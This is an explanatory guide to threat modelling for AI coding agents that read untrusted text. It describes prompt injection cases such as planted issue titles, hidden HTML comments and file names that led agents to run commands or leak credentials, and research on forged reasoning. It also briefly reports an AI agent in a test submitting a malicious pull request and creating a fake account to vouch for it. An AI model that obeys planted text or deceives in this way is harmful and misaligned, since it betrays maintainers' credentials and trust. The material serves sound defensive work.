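# Threat modelling for software that feeds untrusted text to an AI model that can act

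## How text becomes action in an AI agent, and what a threat model is

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator did not give. When language models only answered questions in a chat window, the usual result was an odd or embarrassing answer. Developers now connect the same models to software that can run commands, edit files and post comments, so text written by a stranger can lead to a change in someone's code or a leaked password. Security engineers normally work through such problems in advance by writing a threat model, which describes what a system protects, from whom, how the protection could fail and what the engineers will do about it.

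An agent is a language model that ordinary software, called the harness, runs in a loop. The harness gathers the model's input, carries out the actions the model chooses and enforces its permissions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contrasts an agent with a bare model, which takes one input and emits one output. An agent also keeps state from step to step, makes plans and changes its surroundings through tools.

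Code repositories are a good place to watch this happen, because strangers write in them all the time and developers let agents work there. Six terms recur:

- A repository is the store that holds a project's files and the history of changes to them.
- A fork is a person's own copy of a repository, which they can change without asking the project's maintainers.
- An issue is a discussion thread attached to a repository, usually a bug report or a request. On a public project almost anyone with an account can open one.
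- A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, which an outsider can often submit from a fork.
- A runner is the temporary machine on which a repository's automated jobs run, such as its tests.
- A token is a credential that lets a program act on a repository or service within set permissions.

### One request, followed through the loop

Suppose a user opens an issue about wrong week numbers in a small calendar library, and the maintainer asks a coding agent to investigate and fix the bug, with nobody involved intending any harm.

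The harness first assembles a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, a description of the tools the model may request, and the maintainer's request. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this step in Codex, the company's coding agent, where the user's input becomes part of a set of textual instructions for the model. The model has not yet received the issue, so the text it produces next should be a tool call, a structured request to fetch the issue. The model cannot fetch anything itself, so the harness parses the tool call, checks it against the permissions, fetches the issue with the maintainer's token, and adds the issue's text to the end of the prompt.

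Then the model runs again on the longer prompt. It may output a request to open a source file, then one to edit it, then one to run the tests. Each time, the harness carries out the request and appends the result. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes the same division of labour, in which the model reasons at each step and the harness executes commands, collects outputs, manages permissions and decides when the loop is done. The loop stops when the model outputs an ordinary message, such as a note that it has fixed the bug. OpenAI explains that if the maintainer replies, the prompt for the new turn also includes the earlier messages and tool calls. The text of the issue can therefore stay in the prompt long after the model has finished with it, unless the harness trims or condenses the history.

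The model only produces text. Every effect on the repository comes from the harness, which acts with somebody's credentials. After a few passes, the prompt contains text written by the operator, the maintainer, the user who filed the issue and whoever wrote the source file.

Suppose the person who filed the issue had also included a few sentences asking the agent to do something the maintainer never wanted. The harness fetches the issue as before. If the model responds with a tool call that serves that request, the harness receives a well-formed instruction from its own model and carries it out with the maintainer's token, unless a permission rule forbids the action. This attack requires no password and no bug in the harness's code.

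### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had published examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was told to translate a passage into French. When the passage contained an instruction, GPT-3 followed it instead of translating it, even when the prompt included a warning that the passage might contain such tricks. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the term and explained that the trick was a security problem because developers were already building products that joined a fixed instruction to whatever a user typed and sent the result to the model as one string. A few days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to post nonsense and, in one case, a threat against the president.

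In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the system himself. Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, through content the model reads while doing someone else's task. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Bing's assistant could read the web page a user had open, and instructions on that page affected its answers even when the user could not see them. With code completion, the planted text could sit in code that a developer imported from someone else's repository. Writing in early 2023, before most of today's coding agents existed, the researchers compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code and warned that more autonomy would make the risk worse.

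Whether an injection is direct or indirect affects who needs protection. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, and ordinary account permissions already limit what that user can reach. In indirect injection, the user is honest, and the attacker uses that user's permissions, which may be wide. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that an indirect attacker needs no access to the user's prompt, the model or the machine. It may be enough to control a single resource that the agent is likely to open, such as issue text or a repository file.

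The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) offers a slightly different definition, which is useful to developers because it puts the mistake in the design. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, describes developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt and then treat the response as if a robust boundary separated the two. One example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction in the CV. The system accepts the file because it is built to read CVs.

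### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Databases had a problem that looks much the same. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds a query by pasting a visitor's username into a line of SQL, so a visitor can enter a username that contains SQL and the database will execute it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the query with a placeholder and supplies the username separately. The database engine can never interpret the username as part of the command, however the attacker phrases it.

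In 2022 Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, with one input for the instructions and others for named blocks of data, but he had no idea whether anyone could build it. A reader then told him that one OpenAI model already accepted an instruction and an input as separate parameters, and that injections in the input still worked. Within the week, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

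David C goes further and calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because it suggests to experienced web developers that a clean fix exists. A database engine executes instructions and stores data or uses it in queries, so a fix can enforce an existing difference. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. In David C's phrase, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark which passages are data, or try to detect attacks, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying mechanism lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and that developers should work on making it less likely and less harmful. He also worries about timing. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites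 and few had dealt with the risk, and it took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults.

We can conclude from this argument that nothing in the architecture guarantees the separation, but we cannot infer how often a given model will fail. A model could in principle learn to make the distinction almost every time, and model providers train for that. They wrap each part of the prompt in role tags, which are special markers for the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools. Training is supposed to teach the model to treat text in a tool-output tag as information, not as instructions it must follow. People outside the provider normally cannot insert the real markers, because the software neutralises typed imitations. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether the tags actually determine how the model treats the text inside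 them.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They wrapped neutral snippets of web text in each of five role tags in turn, then trained a simple classifier to detect the tag from a model's internal activations. Because the words were identical in all five copies, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. The classifier's average score for how strongly the model's reasoning passages registered as reasoning was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags.

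Writing that sounds like reasoning leaves the same internal trace as the reasoning tag, and when style and tag conflict, the trace matches the style. The researchers call this role confusion and found it for other roles too. Across four models and 200 real conversations, text in the style of a user registered as user text at 76–88% even inside tool-output tags, which is roughly where an instruction planted in an issue would appear.

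The researchers then tested whether this changes behaviour. They attached forged reasoning, written in the target model's own style, to 313 harmful requests. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the bare requests and about 60% of those with forged reasoning. When another model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the style, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. This suggests that the target models were responding more to the style than to the argument. Forgeries with absurd justifications also worked about as well as plausible ones.

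The drop from 61% to 10% concerns forged reasoning typed into a chat, so it doesn't measure how an agent handles ordinary planted commands. A second experiment came closer to testing that. In 1,000 attempts, an agent given a simple summarising task read a web page containing a command to send a secret file elsewhere. The researchers kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The attack's success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. This is good evidence for the mechanism, and the researchers could measure how strongly the command registered as user text before the model produced any output.

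It is less clear how far the result extends. The classifiers covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models remain untested. In a plain-language account of the work, Ye and colleagues write that leading closed models now mostly withstand the forged-reasoning attack. They think these models have learned to distrust text that resembles reasoning, without getting better at telling who wrote it. Outsiders will find that hard to check because the method needs access to a model's internals. For developers, role tags probably help, but a permission system cannot rely on them because they influence the model's behavior without controlling it.

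### The confused deputy

The confused deputy, an older idea from computer security, explains why a misread sentence can do so much damage. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from a nearly true story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The operators gave it permission to write to its own system directory, where it recorded usage statistics in a file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost. In Hardy's analysis, the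 compiler had authority from both the user and the operators, but no way to specify which it was using for a given file.

The agent in the calendar library is in a similar position to the compiler in Hardy's story, because it acts with the maintainer's token while processing a stranger's words. Microsoft (2025) includes this kind of failure among the possible results of indirect prompt injection, describing it as "performing unintended actions using the user's credentials".

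Hardy also asked which part of the compiler was at fault. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. The same can happen to an agent. A harness that only summarises issues for a maintainer may run for a year without incident. If someone then gives it a token that can change code, a sentence planted in an issue can do far more damage, even though the model, the prompt and the issues have not changed. Hardy considered having the compiler check for suspicious file names but rejected the idea, because some such requests are legitimate and the list of sensitive files keeps growing. David C is similarly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can always reword them.

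The compiler's problem has a solution that does not fully carry over to a language model. Hardy's solution was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. When the user gives the compiler a capability instead of a file name, the compiler can no longer accidentally use the operators' authority on the user's file. This works because a programmer can make the compiler use the right capability for each job. David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" with no equivalent solution. He advises developers to assume the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools, and to constrain the system's actions with safeguards that do not depend on a model. Developers can still use part of Hardy's solution, because the harness is ordinary software and they can give it a token that works for only one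 narrow task.

### The four questions of threat modelling

Threat modelling exists for decisions such as which token to use for which task. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. Most modern versions follow four questions, which Shostack (2024) explains in detail in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*.

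The first question is "What are we working on?" Shostack objects to the common rewording "What are we building?" because it implies that a team must analyse the whole system, including parts it finished long ago. Teams often answer with a data flow diagram, which shows the people, programs and stores in a system and the data that moves between them. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* also has teams list their assets, including intangible ones such as customer trust. In the example, the assets would include the library's code, the maintainer's token and any private files on the machine.

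Engineers then mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes between parties with different levels of trust. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* gives the example of the line between the public internet and a private network, and notes that a system may need to validate or block data that crosses such a line. For the calendar library, the data flows from the stranger to the issue, through the harness into the prompt, through the model into a tool call, and through the harness again to the repository. The boundary between the stranger and the project is easy to spot, but the prompt is easier to get wrong. A developer can draw a line inside the prompt between the maintainer's request and the issue, but nothing forces the model to treat the two differently. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, from February 2026,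 therefore treats the assembly of the prompt as a separate security boundary.

Once the issue has entered the prompt, the safest assumption is that the stranger may have influenced anything the model outputs. That puts a second boundary between the model's output and the harness's actions. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, goes further and recommends treating the model itself as a potential attacker and denying it any asset an attacker should not have. This is a rule about where to put permissions and does not assume the model is hostile, so it applies even to a model that behaves well nearly all the time.

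The question "What can go wrong?" is worded plainly so that people without security training can answer it. For the library, planted text might lead the agent to edit an unrelated file or put something private in a public comment. The agent might also make a bad change without an attacker, and Microsoft counts such accidents as threats in its 2026 guidance. Microsoft also recommends prioritizing threats by impact and using likelihood to shape the response, rather than ranking them by harm multiplied by likelihood, because something that happens once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a very large service. A small project with one agent has far fewer interactions, but an attacker who can open issues for free can try more than once.

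The third question is "What are we going to do about it?" Shostack's four options are to mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. The maintainer could eliminate the danger of planted text changing code through the agent by giving the agent no write access. Requiring approval before each change would mitigate the danger but would take up the maintainer's time. Accepting some risk is also legitimate if the maintainer has looked at what could be lost. Microsoft expects some risk to remain in AI systems and focuses on limiting how far a failure can spread.

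The last question is "Did we do a good job?", which the manifesto softens to "a good enough job". Shostack uses it to ask whether the work was effective and whether it was efficient. Some of the checking is mechanical, such as confirming that a diagram exists, that the team found and recorded threats, and that someone fixed the problems. Hardy's compiler would have passed any such check on the day its programmers finished it, so a team should return to the questions whenever someone widens an agent's permissions.

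## Deciding whether prompt injection belongs in the threat model

A developer who asks "What can go wrong?" about software with a language model in it has to decide whether prompt injection deserves an entry. Three questions settle most cases:

1. Could an outsider have written any of the text the model reads?
2. What can the model's output cause before something else checks it?
3. Would the worst such result matter?

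Prompt injection belongs in the threat model if an outsider could have written some of the text and the worst result the model could cause unchecked would matter. Otherwise the developer can leave it out, but should write down which condition was not met, because adding a data source or a permission can change that.

An outsider is anyone the operator does not trust. Text counts as an outsider's if an outsider could have written it, even if one probably did not. The developer therefore has to list everything the harness might add to the prompt during a run, such as the stranger's issue in the calendar library.

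A person, or ordinary software that can refuse the action, has to check the model's output. The model's own judgement doesn't count as a check because planted text may already have influenced it. A reply on a screen usually has no effect until somebody reads it, whereas a tool call can do whatever the harness permits. Microsoft (2026) found that AI pull request reviewers from different vendors on GitHub all put untrusted text in the prompt and treat the model's output as something to act on.

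To find the worst result an attack could have, the developer can assume, as David C does, that the attacker controls the model's tools directly. An attack's likelihood of success matters later, when the developer decides how much protection to pay for.

### What the published rules cover

The best-known shortcut is to check for the three capabilities described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who can get text in front of an agent with all three can trick it into fetching the private data and sending it out. External communication includes web requests for images and links that the user clicks, since both can carry data.

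Willison's example is GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. It let an agent read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read the user's private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed their contents. He advises users to avoid combining these abilities. Vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route through which stolen data would leave, but no vendor can do that for a user who combines tools from several makers.

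The trifecta covers only data theft. If the calendar library is entirely public and its agent runs on a machine with no private data, the agent lacks one of the three capabilities. It therefore doesn't meet the trifecta's conditions, even if a planted sentence could make it push faulty code to everyone who uses the library.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) partly closes this gap. Meta lists three properties:

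- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these three properties in a session, which lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three should not run on its own, and needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

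Meta gives the example of an email assistant that a spam message tries to turn against its owner. The developer could remove A, the untrusted input, by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders. Running it in a test environment with no real data would remove B, the access to private information. To remove C, the ability to act externally on its own, the developer could let it write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

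In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison welcomed Meta's addition of changing state, because the trifecta had missed attacks that change state. In a later correction, he objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as safe. He thinks that combination can do harm even without access to anything private.

Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a "sensitive system". Meta's examples of the A and C pairing are a test environment and a browser with no saved logins, where a planted instruction can do little damage. But other people install code from the calendar library's repository. If that makes the repository sensitive, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. If "sensitive" only means confidential, the same agent has two and passes. The stricter reading seems right, but it requires the maintainer to judge whether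 the damage would matter, and counting properties can't replace that judgement.

Meta acknowledges other limits. The rule targets the most serious consequences of prompt injection and leaves out lesser ones, such as misinformation in a reply. It also doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, and a design that satisfies it can still fail when a user approves an action without reviewing it.

In the NCSC's advice, David C treats prompt injection as a residual risk, meaning one that remains after every safeguard. He suggests that a system whose security cannot tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model. The trifecta and the Rule of Two, which both count a system's properties, do not include the option of not building it.

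He also passes on a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule gives the clearest answer for the calendar library. A stranger can't push code to the repository, so an agent that has read a stranger's issue shouldn't be able to either. But the rule can be too strict. Strangers usually can't label issues on someone else's project, so the rule would also stop an agent from labelling the issues it reads. If labelling is all the agent can do, the worst result may be a wrong label, and a maintainer could reasonably make an exception.

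### Five systems compared

The table applies the three questions to five common designs. The answers assume that the harness really enforces the limits in the left-hand column.

| System | Could an outsider have written text the model reads? | What can the output cause before something else checks it? | Would the worst result matter? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser of one's own notes | No, if the owner wrote all of them | A summary on the owner's screen | Rarely | Leave it out and record the assumption about who wrote the notes |
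| Public chatbot without tools | Yes, every user types into it | A reply to the person who asked | Sometimes, if the prompt contains a secret or people rely on the answers | Include direct injection and keep secrets out of the prompt |
| Issue labeller limited to fixed labels | Yes, anyone who can open an issue | One label from a list | Usually not, unless a label starts another job or hides an urgent report | Include a short entry and probably accept the risk |
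| Reviewer that only comments | Yes, anyone who can open a pull request | A comment containing anything the agent could read | Yes, if credentials or private files are within reach, or if people merge on its word | Include it |
| Agent that pushes fixes | Yes, through issues, pull requests and files | Changed code, and any automated jobs that the change starts | Yes | Include it and treat it as a leading threat |

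The answer for the summariser is the easiest to overturn, because people paste web pages and save emails into their notes, and both can contain an outsider's words. Even then, the worst result may be a misleading summary if the program displaying it can't send anything out. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent shows why that condition needs checking. It could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison reports that those messages could contain external images, and that when the user opened a message, the request for the image could leak links to the user's files.

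The harness has to enforce the labeller's limit. Cline, an open-source coding agent, had an issue-sorting job that ran whenever anyone opened an issue. The prompt contained the issue's title, and the maintainers had allowed the agent to run shell commands. The job had no access to the credentials for publishing releases, but it shared stored files with the release job, and a security researcher, Adnan Khan, found a route from a planted title to those credentials through the shared files. Cline was slow to act on his report, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version of the software, which has since been retracted. A maintainer who classified the job by its purpose, labelling issues, would have put it in the wrong row of the table.

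A reviewer that only comments can still do harm, because it can publish sensitive data in a comment. How much harm depends on what else is on the runner. If the agent can run commands on a runner that holds an API key, the worst outcome includes public exposure of that key.

A check between output and effect changes the answer most for the agent that pushes fixes. By default, Anthropic's general-purpose GitHub action has Claude commit to a new branch and supply a link, and a person must open the pull request before the change can reach the main code. The branch already exists by then, so the maintainer still needs to know which automated jobs, if any, run on new branches.

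### Users who attack the system and strangers who attack the user

The chatbot is the only one of the five systems whose attacker is also its user, so a successful attack usually does no more than produce strange output in the attacker's own conversation. Google gives a similar reason in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* for not paying for jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model break its own content rules. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, so Google finds it hard to assess the harm. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* likewise typically gives no award for prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker.

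Willison thinks many developers miss this distinction. They take "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, conclude that it's an embarrassment for the model vendor rather than a problem for them, and overlook the case where a third party attacks their users.

A user who types into a system can still hurt other people if the model has more authority than that user. nccdavid gives the hypothetical example of a model that compares financial records and can therefore read several customers' data at once. In June 2026, it came to light that Meta had connected its support chatbot to the account recovery process, and attackers had asked it to attach a new email address to someone else's Instagram account. Willison doubts that this qualifies as prompt injection, since the attackers didn't need a trick. The name hardly matters for a threat model, because the chatbot's output could hand over an account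 before anything else checked who was asking.

Vendors take the third-party case much more seriously. Microsoft's severity scale for AI vulnerabilities rates an injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without a click from the victim. If the victim has to click, the rating drops to important. An injection that only changes the model's wording counts as a content issue. Google's bounty programme of October 2025 makes a similar distinction. SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections and jailbreaks were out of scope as such, while attacks that modify a victim's account or data were in scope. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's examples included an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door.

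OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent only if the attack works at least half the time. That is a sensible rule for keeping a bounty programme manageable, but a poor safety threshold for developers. An attacker can easily open twenty issues, and if a planted instruction worked one time in ten and the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

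### Common reasons for leaving it out

Developers who leave prompt injection out usually have a reason, and most of the reasons hold under some conditions.

A private repository is a good reason to leave prompt injection out of the threat model if only trusted people can write to it and the agent reads nothing else. But coding agents usually read much more, including web documentation, customers' bug reports and packages that the project depends on. In March 2026, the security firm PromptArmor disclosed an attack on Snowflake's Cortex agent in which a user asked the agent to review a repository with planted text in its README. The agent could run certain commands without approval, and it ended up running the attacker's code. Willison notes that Snowflake has since fixed the flaw. A private repository also supplies one part of the trifecta, because it gives the agent private data that could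 be leaked.

Knowing the contributors helps if the project also knows where their text came from. Meta proposes something like this for an internal coding agent with wide powers, which would filter every source by the lineage of its authors. A list of trusted accounts is weaker, because an honest colleague could pass on a file containing an attacker's text. Håkon Måløy showed in July 2026 that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into the next document it helped to write. Projects may also be wrong about who their contributors are. The same month, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute with some safeguards switched off, an AI agent submitted a malicious pull request to a real project and created a second account to vouch for it. The attempt failed, but Willison's account of it is a reason not to treat a friendly comment history as proof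 of identity.

Another common answer is that a person approves everything. This holds when the person sees the exact action before it takes effect and has the time and knowledge to refuse. But approval doesn't cover what the agent did beforehand, so a maintainer who approves each merge hasn't approved the commands the agent ran while preparing the change. The maintainer may also miss a bad request. In a study that Anthropic published, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command.

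Newer models resist planted instructions much better than older ones. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with an automated permission checker. Within weeks, however, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a different kind of attack on the same product that he says works 80% of the time. Better resistance is a good reason to accept a risk whose worst result is tolerable, such as a mislabelled issue. A risk whose worst result is a compromised release still belongs in the threat model, because the developer would otherwise have no plan for an attempt that succeeds.

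### How projects and vendors draw the line

Anthropic plainly states the scope of its *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, a GitHub action that uses AI to review pull requests and comment on possible vulnerabilities. In the README, the company warns that the action is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should be used only on trusted pull requests. It recommends a GitHub setting that makes a maintainer approve each external contributor's workflow before it runs.

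The notice makes clear who may write the text, but it also makes the tool less appealing. A public project would most like help with strangers' pull requests, and under this advice a maintainer has to read those first. Even then, the maintainer could easily miss malicious instructions, because outsiders may hide them in places such as HTML comments and invisible characters, as Anthropic warns in the documentation for its general-purpose action.

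The researcher Aonan Guan later demonstrated the danger on this reviewer and on agents from Google and GitHub. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, a planted pull request title could make Anthropic's reviewer run commands and publish credentials as if they were a security finding. All three companies confirmed the reports, and their responses differed:

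- Anthropic rated its flaw critical, paid $100 and blocked one of the reviewer's tools.
- Google paid $1,337 and added protective wording to its agent's instructions.
- GitHub paid $500 and classified the issue as a known architectural limitation.

Guan objected that Anthropic's reviewer still had more tools than a reviewer needs, and that Google's agent kept the same capabilities as before. Calling something a known limitation may be accurate, but it passes the risk to whoever installs the agent. Google did something similar with Antigravity, its coding application. Willison reported that in November 2025 its bug-hunting page listed data theft and code execution by prompt injection as "known issues", which made them ineligible for rewards while Google worked on fixes.

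In February 2026, Anthropic declined to fix a flaw that the security firm LayerX had reported in Claude Desktop Extensions, which are add-ons that connect Claude to programs on the user's computer. A malicious calendar event could lead to code execution, and the user only had to ask Claude to look at recent events and deal with them. Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. It reasoned that users choose which extensions to install and what they may do, and that this attack required a user who had let them run without permission prompts. LayerX's Roy Paz gave the flaw the maximum severity score and argued that vendors encourage deep access and then disclaim responsibility for the results. The user did grant the permissions, but someone who separately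 approves a calendar reader and a program that runs code may not realise that together they let anyone who can send an invitation attempt to run code.

Several open-source agent projects declare prompt injection out of scope in their security policies, and the better-explained policies do so for reasons other than low likelihood. OpenClaw is a popular personal assistant that works through messaging apps. In its *Security Policy*, the maintainers tell readers to assume that planted content can manipulate the model. They reject reports of injection alone because they rely on other boundaries, such as login checks, tool rules, approvals and a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach). They also assume one trusted operator per installation. However, the sandbox is off by default, and the maintainers also reject reports that show only that commands then run on the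 host machine. With the sandbox off, an injection could do serious damage without involving anything the project would call a vulnerability.

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy*, which covers its personal agent, has a similar exclusion and explains it more fully. The policy treats only the operating system's isolation as a boundary against a hostile model. It describes the agent's approval prompt as a way to catch honest mistakes, since no list of dangerous commands can be complete. It therefore does not count "prompt injection per se" as a vulnerability, but it does count an injection that escapes the declared isolation. For agents that read the open web or incoming email, the developers support only setups that sandbox the whole agent. The default setup runs commands directly on the host, so connecting it to a public inbox is unsupported.

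Smaller projects tend to give shorter reasons. The openwar project excludes injection attacks on the model as "an active research area, not a runtime security boundary". OpenAgent excludes injections that only affect the quality of responses and don't go beyond what the agent already has authority to do. That wording excludes harmless changes to responses, but readers could easily apply it too broadly. An agent with permission to push code stays within its authority, like any confused deputy, when an injection makes it push an attacker's code.

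odek's *Security* page takes the opposite approach for another small open-source agent. It lists prompt injection first among the threats that the software should resist, followed by users who approve requests by reflex, and puts malicious users out of scope. The difference from Hermes Agent is smaller than it looks, since both projects assume an honest operator and a model that strangers can fool. A vulnerability policy settles which reports the maintainers will treat as flaws in their own code. A threat model has to cover the whole installation, including the risks that upstream projects have declined. A developer who builds on OpenClaw or Hermes Agent should therefore read the exclusions as a list of jobs that now belong to them.

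Developers who decide to exclude prompt injection can learn from older projects how to record that decision. *Not a security issue* (2026) examines the policy of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, which lists sixteen kinds of bug that its maintainers don't consider security issues and gives a reason for each. For example, the policy excludes attacks that depend on tricking someone into running a crafted curl command, because an attacker who can do that could get the person to run something worse. The reasons let readers apply the list to cases its writers didn't anticipate. For the summariser, a useful entry would be that prompt injection is out of scope because the owner wrote every note and the output appears only on the owner's screen. Anyone who later adds email import can then see that the exclusion no longer applies.

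## What it means that every string in a repository is attack surface

A system's attack surface is all the places where an attacker can put something into it. An ordinary program that handles a repository ignores the meaning of most of the repository's text. A coding agent's model may read any of that text, from an issue's title to the error message of a failing test, and nothing in the model's architecture guarantees that it will treat the text as data rather than as instructions. A threat model for a coding agent should therefore list the kinds of text the agent may read. For each kind, the developer should record who can write it, whether anyone reviews it before the agent reads it, and how it reaches the model.

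Text can reach the model in three ways:

- The harness loads it as instructions.
- A workflow, which is an automated job defined in the repository, inserts it into the prompt.
- The agent finds it while working.

### The inventory

The table covers the calendar library, assuming the project is public and its agents run automatically on strangers' issues and pull requests. The last column gives the usual route.

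| Text | Who can write it | Does anyone review it first? | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instruction file on the main branch | Maintainers, contributors whose changes they merged, and sometimes an agent | Yes, if maintainers read it before merging | Loaded at the start of each run |
| Agent instruction file in an unmerged pull request | Anyone who can open a pull request | No | Loaded, if the job works on the pull request's files |
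| Shared rule files and skills (packaged instructions for a type of task) | Whoever published them | Only if the developer reads them before installing | Loaded once installed |
| Issue titles and bodies | Anyone with an account | No | Inserted by a job that sorts or answers issues |
| Pull request titles and descriptions | Anyone who can open a pull request | No | Inserted by a review job |
| Comments | Anyone who can comment | No | Inserted, alone or with the whole thread |
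| Branch names | The author of the pull request | No | Inserted as background about the change |
| Build and test logs | Whoever wrote the code, tests or packages that ran | No | Inserted by a job that repairs failed builds |
| Commit messages (notes attached to each saved change) | The author of the commit | Sometimes, before merging | Found when the agent reads the project's history |
| Code, code comments and documentation | Contributors | Yes once merged, but not in an open pull request | Found when the agent opens a file or reads the proposed change |
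| Test data and file names | Contributors | Often only at a glance | Found when the agent opens a file or lists a folder |
| Dependencies (outside packages the project uses) | Developers of other projects | Rarely line by line | Found when the agent looks into a package |

The same string can reach the model by different routes, depending on the harness. The calendar library's agent requested the stranger's issue, whereas a workflow that labels new issues would insert the text before the model ran. Guidance files can also arrive by different routes. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), which measured whether such files improve an agent's work, put a project's entire AGENTS.md into the agent's standing instructions on every turn in one condition. In another, the agent had a folder of guidance files and selected which ones to open.

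Even strings as short as file names belong in the inventory. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the Windsurf editor, which added file names to the model's prompt. Instructions in a file name could make the agent send out private data without any action by the user.

A maintainer's review protects less than a reader might infer from the third column, because people and agents don't always look at the same things. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN bug bounty programme in which a clean-looking repository exposed Claude Code to prompt injection.

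### Who really wrote the text

On GitHub, a maintainer and an agent can read different versions of the same issue. GitHub displays issues as formatted pages, but most agents receive the raw text, including HTML comments, which don't appear on the page. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text and found some in 3.4% of them. Most of it had nothing to do with agents. They confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text directed at AI, of which 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent.

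One of those attacks, from July 2026, was in an issue on the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The visible part was an ordinary bug report about API keys with special characters. The hidden part was addressed to the agent that checks for duplicate issues. It contained a request to put the job's token somewhere it could leak, and the correct name of one of that agent's tools. Nine of the 43 attacks included internal names like this, so Nakibly and Babo conclude that the attackers had read the projects' workflows first.

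Closing an issue does not remove its text. In a follow-up check in November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with the hidden text intact, including some in issues that maintainers had closed. Only one of the attacked projects had removed the item containing the attack. An agent that searches old issues for duplicates or background could still read the remaining hidden text, so the inventory should include closed threads.

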